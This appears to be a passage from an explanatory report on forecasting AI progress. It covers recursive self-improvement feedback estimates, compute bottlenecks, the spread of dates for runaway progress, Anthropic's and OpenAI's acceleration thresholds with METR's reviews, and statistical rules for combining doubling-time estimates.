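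An r of 1 also does not mean that AI progress sustains itself today, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two more numbers to get the strength of the present feedback:

feedback = r × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency)

The last number is about 6.5, from the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the logarithm of training compute. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. With r at 1, this happens only if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

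To estimate how much each point adds, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of this period and, by the end, the 4x gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Spreading a factor of 4 over 16 points gives about 9% per point, which is below 15%, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

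This conclusion depends on using 3x for algorithmic efficiency. The next table replaces 3x with two other estimates from the previous section and keeps the rest of the calculation the same.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Effort needed per ECI point | Feedback at 4x uplift | Feedback at 2x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6x | 1.63 | 9% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10x | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

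At 10x a year and a 4x uplift, AI progress would already be sustaining itself. The 6x estimate arguably fits this calculation better than 3x, since it comes from the same kind of benchmark score as the index.

However, there are good reasons to doubt the 4x column. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their uplift, and coding is only part of research. Effort may also now be growing much faster than 3x, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. On the other hand, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point seems to have been rising. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

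Feedback below 1 still speeds up software progress. If staff and chips keep growing, feedback of 0.56 eventually makes software improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback, because 1/(1 − 0.56) is about 2.3. With feedback of 0.9, it improves ten times as fast. Over a few years, feedback just below 1 could therefore look much like feedback just above it.

The calculation also leaves out the revenue that better AI brings in, which can buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that this feedback loop adds to the one through software. Their combined strength could exceed 1 even if neither does alone, but nobody has yet estimated it.

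Returns to AI research might also exceed 1 only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes, and AI can improve only one. As that process gets cheaper, the other comes to account for nearly all the cost, and further improvements barely reduce the total. Some parts of the software also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

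### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

All of this assumes that more research labour produces more research. But AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips, and a million automated researchers might be left waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

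The parameter that matters here is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Say that labour and experimental compute begin equally important, and combine according to

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Then let labour grow a thousandfold while compute stays fixed:

| σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
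| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 1 | 32x |
| 2 | 266x |

If σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can increase research effort with compute held fixed. At σ = 0.5, a million times as much labour would at most double research effort. At σ = 0, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate σ for leading AI companies, using changes in the relative price of labour and compute. In their baseline model the two inputs are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the feedback loop, but in their alternative model they are strong complements, with σ close to 0, and automated researchers achieve little unless compute grows too.

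The alternative model accounts for the fact that experiments at the scale of the largest models need more compute as those models grow. If a company gets ten times the chips while its largest models also take ten times as much compute, a researcher who can learn from small models can run ten times as many experiments, but one who needs full-size models can run no more than before. The two values of σ therefore reflect different views of how AI research works, so a forecaster should not average them.

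Eth and Davidson (2025) examine the same bottleneck in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought. They accept that limited chips and long training runs would slow progress, but argue in Forethought's newsletter that there are plausible ways around both. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so AI researchers could run them ever faster on the same chips. This works if lessons from experiments that use little computing power carry over to the largest models. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found give some reason to doubt that they do.

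An experiment could settle more than another regression would. Whitfill and Wu had poor data on wages and research compute, and they plan randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper experiment would vary the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

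Most estimates of runaway progress depend on an unstated condition, that experiments are not the bottleneck. The model of Li and colleagues, for example, has no term for compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that it covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI, and that its conclusions do not apply if experiments are the bottleneck. It separates two effects of better software, which makes each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

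### A spread of dates even when r is known

Suppose r were known exactly and chips were plentiful. The date would still be uncertain, because discoveries come at irregular times. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate ideas that arrive at random, more often as software improves, and calculate how the dates spread out. With r at 1.39 and the same starting growth rate, the result depends on how much each idea improves the software:

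| Each idea improves software by | Average wait | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| a factor of 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| a factor of 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

If progress consists of many small ideas, lucky and unlucky waits cancel out, but if it takes a few big ones, most of the time is spent waiting for the first two or three, and a single long wait can delay progress by a year. Nobody has measured how much progress a typical idea contributes, so the width of the range is as much a guess as its centre.

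As the date approaches, the remaining wait shrinks, but its uncertainty stays the same in proportion. With ideas that double software quality, the 90% range for the wait is always 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. A safety measure that takes a year to prepare has at least a 95% chance of being ready in time only if work starts while that doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example it is 4.5 months on the first day, so even starting then is too late to reach 95%.

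Planners also cannot count on waiting for proof that progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every idea arrive and knows both the starting rate and how sharply progress would accelerate. If each idea doubles software quality, the observer needs nine ideas to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with 95% reliability. Those ideas take an average of 17.3 months to arrive, leaving only 1.7 months. If each idea improves quality by 1%, the observer can decide after 6.6 months, with ten months left. Real observers see only model releases and company announcements, so they would need longer.

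### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

Chan and colleagues stress that r is uncertain and cite an estimate with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues turn this interval into a probability distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a median of 1.23. If that single value is used with the starting rate above, the model's output becomes infinite after about 27 months.

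The distribution gives a 74% probability that r is above 1. In the other 26% of cases, runaway progress never happens. If r is only slightly above 1, the wait until progress diverges can be very long. Across all cases where r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Overall, there is a 63% chance of divergence within five years, an 11% chance of divergence later than that, and a 26% chance that it never happens. The mean wait is infinite even among cases where r is above 1, so it is no use as a central value.

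A median just above 1 is an even worse basis for a forecast. If the median moves from 0.95 to 1.05 and the width of the distribution stays the same, the probability that r is above 1 rises from 44% to 56%, which should have only a modest effect on anyone's plans. But a forecaster who reports only what happens at the median would go from predicting that progress fades to predicting that it runs away. Readers of either forecast would not learn that the evidence was close to even.

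A forecaster should report the probability that r is above 1, along with its conditions. The 74% probability applies if AI has fully automated its own research and chips are not the bottleneck. For someone who considers Whitfill and Wu's two models equally likely and thinks strong complementarity would prevent runaway progress, the probability would fall to 37%. Any doubt about full automation would lower it further. The 74% also depends on the interval, which Li and colleagues say their calculation does not validate.

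Forecasts of actual events, which allow for all these conditions at once, have been lower. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. These forecasts are compatible with the 74%, because they concern a different event with a deadline. They also predate most of the recent evidence that AI speeds up research.

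GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the working paper by Chan and colleagues, calls the evidence preliminary and says that automation "could" compress years of progress into months. That wording is consistent with an interval for r that includes 1. The summary also urges heads of government to prepare, which makes sense even if the central forecast for r is not above 1, because governments prepare for pandemics and wars that they consider much less likely than 37%.

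## The baseline pace in company safety thresholds

Anthropic has promised extra precautions if AI doubles the pace of AI research, and OpenAI has promised them if AI makes it five times as fast, whether or not the acceleration sustains itself. Both thresholds are multiples of normal progress, so someone has to decide which past period was normal. The choice matters because AI progress sped up so much in 2024 that twice the 2023 pace is barely faster than the 2025 pace.

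### How the two companies define the threshold

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which began in 2023 as a public promise to hold back models that could cause catastrophes until adequate safeguards exist. The March 2025 version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) based the threshold on the effective compute of the world's most capable model, which had to grow as much in one year as it would in two at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Effective compute grows by multiplication, so doubling the pace means squaring the yearly factor. If normal growth is tenfold a year, the threshold is a hundredfold, not twentyfold.

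The February 2026 version kept the reference period. Anthropic gives its wording as "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either overall progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and called the change minor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its report on Anthropic, summarises the policy's threshold as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in compute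 or other inputs.

Between February and July, Anthropic changed its baseline from the average pace over a period with stated dates to the fastest pace over a period without them. The fastest pace in a period is at least as high as the average, so unless AI already contributed much by early 2024, the change either raised the threshold or left it unchanged.

OpenAI uses the pace of progress in 2024 as its baseline. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the self-improvement threshold, which a model crosses by causing a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustainably for several months. OpenAI's example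 is a step like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A superhuman research-scientist agent would also cross the threshold, whatever the pace.

### One pace, two verdicts

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gained about 8 points a year on its Capabilities Index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the pace was about 16 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. That raises the pace since GPT-5 to about 19 points a year, though the increase from 16 comes from a single model.

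Anthropic's own models have improved faster. METR's trend line for them, which includes unreleased models, uses the company's version of the index. It rises by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then.

| Pace measured | Points a year | Against 8 | Against 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 2.0x | 1.07x |
| Frontier, GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 19 | 2.4x | 1.3x |
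| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 29 | 3.6x | 1.9x |

A twofold threshold is 16 points a year on the older baseline and 30 on the newer one. The frontier as a whole has reached 16 but is nowhere near 30, while Anthropic's models are well past 16 and just short of 30. (The 3.6x is rough, because it compares two versions of the index.)

The older baseline is also harder to measure. Epoch AI's scores go back only to December 2021, and it advises caution about those from before 2023, so the index does not reliably cover most of the period from 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI also puts the 2024 acceleration at 90% on the index but 40% on METR's time horizons. Double the older pace would therefore be just 5% above the recent pace on the index, but 43% above it on time horizons.

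OpenAI's reference year, 2024, includes the April change of pace, so five times the 2024 pace could mean either 40 or 75 points a year. Even Anthropic's 29 is below both. If "several months" means three, the frontier would gain 19 points at the higher rate before the condition was met, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A test of pace alone could easily have raised a false alarm in 2024. The new rate of 15 points a year was one point short of double the old rate. Epoch AI also links the acceleration to reasoning models, whose trend is two to three times as steep as that of other models. But people did nearly all the research behind the first reasoning models, and Anthropic's second condition is meant to exclude speed-ups of this kind.

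That condition has proved difficult to judge. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey for its February 2026 risk report. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its questions and their framing, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

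Anthropic stated in the July system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) that the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and did not cross the acceleration threshold. It reached the same conclusion in its August risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration.

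Estimates of the speed-up then rose quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5x or more, which does not rule out a doubling. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, and METR's figure in November was 1.9x. METR attributes the difference between 1.7x and 1.9x to the newer, unreleased models in its data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this. Thezvi points out that, with released models alone, one could still argue that the pace jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and did not otherwise change.

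That same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argues that it already has. Which is right depends partly on how much of the speed-up has to come from AI. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of it, or 11 of the 14 extra points a year. If only those 11 points count, the speed-up is 1.7x, as Lifland and colleagues calculated, and the threshold is still some way off. If the whole speed-up counts as long as AI plausibly caused most of it, the figure is 1.9x, and METR's confidence interval extends well past 2x. Cotra's summary of the policy fits this second reading better. On the older baseline the distinction would not matter, because AI's 11 points alone exceed the previous pace of 8.

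It is also unclear whose past pace counts as normal. In 2025 Anthropic's policy specified the world's most capable model, but the July threshold, as Cotra summarises it, does not specify whose progress to measure. METR estimates a 1.4x acceleration instead of 1.9x when it includes other developers' models. If Anthropic trailed its competitors in 2025, its own low starting point exaggerates the acceleration, and 1.4x is closer to the truth. But if competitors tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, 1.4x is too low. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae notes.

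### Code, tasks and working time

Anthropic has published other figures that don't measure how fast capabilities improve, though they seem to put the company far past a doubling. They include the eightfold rise in merged code and informal polls in which staff report being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. Claude also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work.

More code does not necessarily mean more research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and always need the two in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then at most double their code output, according to a discussion under a post by Kwa. An eightfold rise suggests that staff now write a lot of code they would not have bothered with before. One commenter described testing more product ideas for less money while finding good ones about as often as before.

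The 26% is the share of Anthropic's model development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person approves the result. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of each one Claude did. The share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to Globaia, but it does not measure how much time anyone saved. If 26% of researchers' working time fell to zero and the rest stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A company could also double its pace without Claude leading any tasks, if Claude helped enough with all of them.

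OpenAI's comparable figure, reported by Fortune (2026), is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. This measures effort, and an agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a person's.

Cotra uses a simple model to connect staff productivity with the overall pace. If growth in training compute stays the same, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress, and only labour speeds up, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes a software speed-up of 2x to 3x, which requires a labour speed-up of 4x to 9x. She raises this to about 10x to account for ideas getting harder to find.

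That is close to the 12x staff report, but Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence. The model is more useful for showing how much the two readings of Anthropic's February wording differed. Doubling researchers' productivity would make software improve about 1.4 times as fast (√2) and raise the overall pace by only 20–30%. A threshold based on productivity would therefore be reached much sooner than one based on capabilities.

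### A fixed baseline or a recent one

A fixed historical baseline does not rise as progress speeds up. Suppose a company instead compared each year's pace with the previous year's, and the pace rose by 40% a year. The company would never observe a doubling, yet after three years progress would be 2.7 times as fast as at the start. Safety work that depends on people, such as testing a model or securing a data centre, would have to keep up with the whole increase.

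But measuring from an old baseline also counts acceleration that didn't come from AI doing research. Against a baseline of 8 points a year, the pace had nearly doubled by mid-2024, and one more point a year from any cause would have reached a twofold threshold. A baseline from just before AI began to help with research isolates the change that Anthropic's threshold is about.

OpenAI uses the 2024 pace as its baseline. Anthropic's baseline comes from the years before AI contributed much. Those years are over, so the baseline is fixed in principle, but the company still has to judge when AI's contribution became "much" and how long a rate must last to count as "sustained". METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. If Anthropic counted the fifth of today's speed-up that METR does not attribute to AI as normal progress, the baseline would rise from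 15 points to 18, and the present pace would be only 1.6 times the baseline.

OpenAI leaves more undefined. The post criticising its threshold points out that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, say how to compare the steps between releases, or specify how long "several months" is. The post proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. This would need no baseline, but two working months is about 334 hours, more than 20 times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably.

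Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR's findings by promising that the company would report how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of points a year it considers normal. It would also have to specify which edition of the index it used, because Epoch AI recalculates its scores as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

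## Rules for choosing a value, compared on the same estimates

Forecasters who rely on other people's estimates can adopt one authority's figure, take the newest, take the median or an average, weight the estimates by precision or past accuracy, choose a deliberately cautious value, or decline to choose a single value. With METR's doubling times, the forecast date for AI first completing month-long software tasks ranges from January 2027 to February 2028, depending on the rule.

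### Do the estimates describe one quantity?

These rules make sense only if the estimates are about the same thing, which can be hard to establish. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The answers produced the 50% dates mentioned earlier, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

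Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Yet the gap between the two dates was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, including one in which people had to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate. Wording clearly affects the answers in this survey. Researchers put a 50% chance of every task being feasible 17 years away when asked for the year, but their answers implied 34 years when they were asked for the probability by given years.

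A further round of the survey still showed a gap, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Whether to combine the two dates depends on what caused the gap. If it comes from the wording, both questions are imperfect measures of one belief, and combining them is sensible. If the researchers understood the questions differently, a date halfway between answers neither. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined them, with moderate confidence that this was an improvement. One of his reasons was that people quote the earlier date far more often than the later one. These are his results:

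| Question | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. The combined 80% date is earlier than both of the dates it is meant to combine, because he also changed the pooling method. The first two rows average everyone's probabilities for each year, so a minority who think full automation will take many centuries can hold the average below 80% for a long time. The last row uses the median probability, which doesn't depend on how extreme that minority is. He calls his confidence in the median "very low", although this choice has a large effect on the results.

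For a doubling time, the equivalent check is to write down what each estimate measures, at what success rate, on what kind of work and over what period. A benchmark trend and Naam's trend for work inside OpenAI would fail this check because they cover different kinds of work. METR's estimates of 196.5 and 88.6 days match on everything except the period, which begins in 2019 for the first and in 2024 for the second, so both could be exactly right.

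### Seven answers from one table

A forecaster may still want one number for the next two years. The table below applies the rules to METR's figures, starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The averages use the longest and shortest doubling times on METR's new task suite.

| Rule | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon of a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority (METR's long-run trend) | 196.5 days | 13x | February 2028 |
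| Newest data | 88.6 days | 302x | January 2027 |
| Median of the three periods | 130.8 days | 48x | June 2027 |
| Arithmetic mean | 143 days | 35x | July 2027 |
| Geometric mean | 132 days | 46x | June 2027 |
| Harmonic mean | 122 days | 63x | May 2027 |
| Weighted by precision | 159 days | 24x | October 2027 |

Adopting an authority's figure saves work and lets critics trace the number's source. But METR publishes several doubling times, so the user still has to choose. People also keep using an authority's old figure after it publishes new ones. Sarma and colleagues' 2026 report for RAND gives the doubling time as roughly seven months since 2019, citing METR's 2025 paper. That is correct for the period, but a reader who takes it for the current pace will assume growth less than half as fast as METR's estimate for the period since 2024.

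"Take the newest" could mean the newest publication or the newest data. METR published its three figures on the same day, so only the date of the data distinguishes them. The two dates can be far apart. For example, the latest round of the researchers' survey was published in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. The newest data are also the noisiest, for the reasons given earlier.

The best argument for using recent rates is evidence that whatever drove recent progress will continue. METR has some evidence of this, at least for Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR examined the company's data for eleven weeks and saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or training data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR also said that it had changed its understanding of these obstacles several times during the review and was not confident in the conclusion. This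 is a reason to use a recent rate to forecast about a year ahead, but not a decade.

The median works well when a few answers are far from the rest. Adamczewski reports that when respondents were asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of every occupation being automated, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. METR's figures have no such outliers. The median of the three periods is the middle one, and it would have been different if METR had also published a trend starting in 2025. The median of all six doubling times from METR's old and new suites is 148 days, halfway between the two suites' figures for models since 2023.

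### Averaging rates, dates and amounts

The three means differ because each averages something different. The arithmetic mean, 143 days, averages waiting times. The wait until a forecast date is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so using this mean gives the average of the two forecast dates. For a working month, those dates are 746 and 337 days after February 2026, which average to 541 days.

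The harmonic mean, 122 days, comes from averaging the two rates of progress in doublings per day. It would be the right choice if AI progressed at the slow rate for one year and at the fast rate for the next. The time horizon would then grow 3.6-fold in the slow year and 17-fold in the fast one, or 63-fold altogether, the same as two years of growth with a 122-day doubling time. The geometric mean, 132 days, differs from both estimates by the same factor, about 1.5. It suits someone who thinks the true doubling time is as likely to be 1.5 times longer than 132 days as 1.5 times shorter.

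None of these means gives the average amount of growth. After two years, growth is 13x at the slow rate and 302x at the fast one, an average of 158x, but the arithmetic-mean doubling time gives only 35x. The average is higher because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined, so the fast rate raises the average far more than the slow rate lowers it. Averaging the inputs gives the same answer as averaging the outcomes only when the outcome varies linearly with the input, as a date does with the doubling time. The general result is called Jensen's inequality.

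No single doubling time reproduces the average growth for every forecast length. The required value is 114 days over six months, 100 days over two years and 94 days over four years. It gets closer to 88.6 days as the forecast gets longer, because the fast case comes to make up nearly all of the average.

A forecaster who needs the average outcome should therefore calculate the outcome for each doubling time, then average the results. But the average can be a poor guide. Starting from 12-hour tasks, the slow rate leads to tasks of about 160 hours after two years, and the fast rate to tasks of about 3,600 hours. The average is about 1,900 hours, nearly a working year, which matches neither forecast. A forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping both forecasts and giving each a probability. The AI Futures Project does something similar with its mixture of three methods.

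### Weighting by precision

Researchers who combine medical trials often give the more precise ones more weight. The usual weight is one over the square of the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary across repeats of the same study. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide.

METR published no interval for its doubling time since 2024, so this calculation uses two of its other estimates: 195.8 days (162–223) for models since 2019 on the old suite, and 130.8 days (107–161) for models since 2023 on the new one. Their standard errors are 15.6 and 13.8 days, so inverse-variance weighting gives them weights of 44% and 56%. The weighted average is 159 days, with a 95% interval of 139 to 180.

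This interval excludes both of the estimates used to calculate it. If two independent studies measured the same doubling time with these standard errors, a gap of 65 days or more would occur less than once in 500 tries. The formula still treats both as estimates of the same quantity, so the result looks more precise than either one. The gap between them shows that the pace since 2023 differs from the pace since 2019.

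The two estimates also share many of the same models and tasks, so an error in one is likely to be in the other, and combining them adds less information than the formula assumes. METR points out that its intervals show how much the doubling time would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, although its two suites overlap substantially. The intervals don't account for the choice of starting year.

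Weighting by precision can also give more weight to estimates that ignore sources of error, because leaving them out narrows the interval. ErnestScribbler found that the intervals for METR's time horizons widen by 14% when the analysis allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people.

A random-effects model assumes that each estimate has its own true value rather than a shared one, and that these true values vary around a common average. The model estimates this variation using the part of the gap between the estimates that sampling error can't explain, which here gives a standard deviation of about 44 days. The weights become almost equal and the average moves to 163 days, with an interval of 99 to 227 days that now includes both original estimates.

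This reflects the uncertainty better, but two estimates are far too few to measure how much doubling times vary between periods. With a standard correction for small numbers of studies, the interval runs from below zero to nearly 600 days. The model also doesn't correct for the data the two estimates share. Even with many periods, it would estimate their average doubling time, whereas a forecaster wants the doubling time for the next period.

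### Weighting by past accuracy

Another approach gives more weight to forecasters who have been right before. Its classic source is John Bates and Clive Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), which combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and got smaller errors than either set had produced alone. If neither forecast is biased, the best weight for the first is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

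Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the two forecasts' errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. If ρ is zero, this is the same as weighting by precision.

Economists later found that a simple average often does at least as well as these carefully estimated weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis suggested in 2009 that this happens because forecasters have to estimate the weights from limited records, and errors in the weights can reduce accuracy more than the right weights would improve it.

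For METR's two intervals, for example, the best weights would reduce the standard error only from 10.4 days, with equal weights, to 10.3 if the errors were independent. But the best weights are very sensitive to the correlation between the errors, which nobody knows. The long-run estimate should get 44% of the weight if the correlation is zero, 38% if it is 0.5 and −7% if it is 0.9. A negative weight means that a higher long-run estimate would lower the combined one.

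None of this justifies averaging METR's figures, which describe different periods. The economist Charles Manski has also noted that averaging owes part of its good reputation to algebra. On any subject, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the forecasters' squared errors, though it can easily be larger than the best forecaster's. If the doubling time over the next two years turns out to be 88.6 days, the average of 143 days will be wrong by about 54 days, and anyone who used the recent trend will be right.

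Track records in AI forecasting are also short and hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. The superforecasters did worst, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when the AI researchers had improved. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* on the website AI as Normal Technology favors forecasting experts over AI experts, citing research in which specialists did worse than people trained in forecasting. Steinhardt's results seem more relevant to a doubling time because they concern AI benchmarks, but they cover only two years. Sarma and colleagues describe turning a record on short-term questions into weights for long-term ones as an open problem.

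For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions from April and May 2026 of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of that year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The last column gives each group's median forecast of the year when the 80% horizon will reach eight hours.

| Group | End of 2026 | Doubling time this implies | Eight hours |
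|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days | 2037 |

The three groups' dates for the eight-hour horizon are up to nine years apart, but their forecasts for 2026 are almost the same, so scoring those forecasts will reveal little about which date to trust. All three groups also expected slower growth in 2026 than METR's long-run trend, which would have given 3.7 hours. METR's rate since 2024 would have given 11 hours.

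### How climate scientists regained a best estimate

Climate scientists have a longer history of disagreeing about equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C. In 2013 it gave only a likely range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, because different kinds of evidence gave different values. In 2021 it again gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

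The best estimate that the IPCC reinstated in 2021 was the midpoint of its 2013 range, so splitting the difference would have given the same number. But the IPCC had much better grounds for it. In 2013, estimates based on the warming observed since the nineteenth century tended to be lower than those from climate models. Researchers later found that one reason was uneven ocean warming, which had so far favoured clouds that reflect sunlight. This cooling effect should weaken as the pattern of warming changes, so the historical record makes the planet look less sensitive than it is.

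Scientists had also learned more about how clouds respond to warming and had better reconstructions of ancient climates. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the historical record and evidence from the distant past, and tested how much the result depended on each. The IPCC drew on the same kinds of evidence and no longer took its range directly from climate models, some of which had begun to project implausibly high warming.

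Researchers made progress by finding out why the estimates differed, as they did with Kaplan's and Chinchilla's scaling exponents. If they had averaged the estimates in 2013, they would not have discovered the bias in the historical estimates.

However, climate sensitivity is only partly comparable to AI's doubling time. Climate sensitivity changes little over a human lifetime, so evidence about it accumulates, and data from the last ice age are still useful. AI's doubling time can change with what companies spend, how they train models and how much AI helps them. A forecaster who knew exactly why progress sped up in 2024 might still not know the pace in 2028.

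### When one kind of error costs more

Planners often choose a cautious value when they are uncertain, but which value is cautious depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a government needs a safety measure to be ready when AI can do a month of software work. Under METR's three doubling times, that would happen 11, 16 or 25 months after February 2026. Suppose also, for illustration, that these dates have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%.

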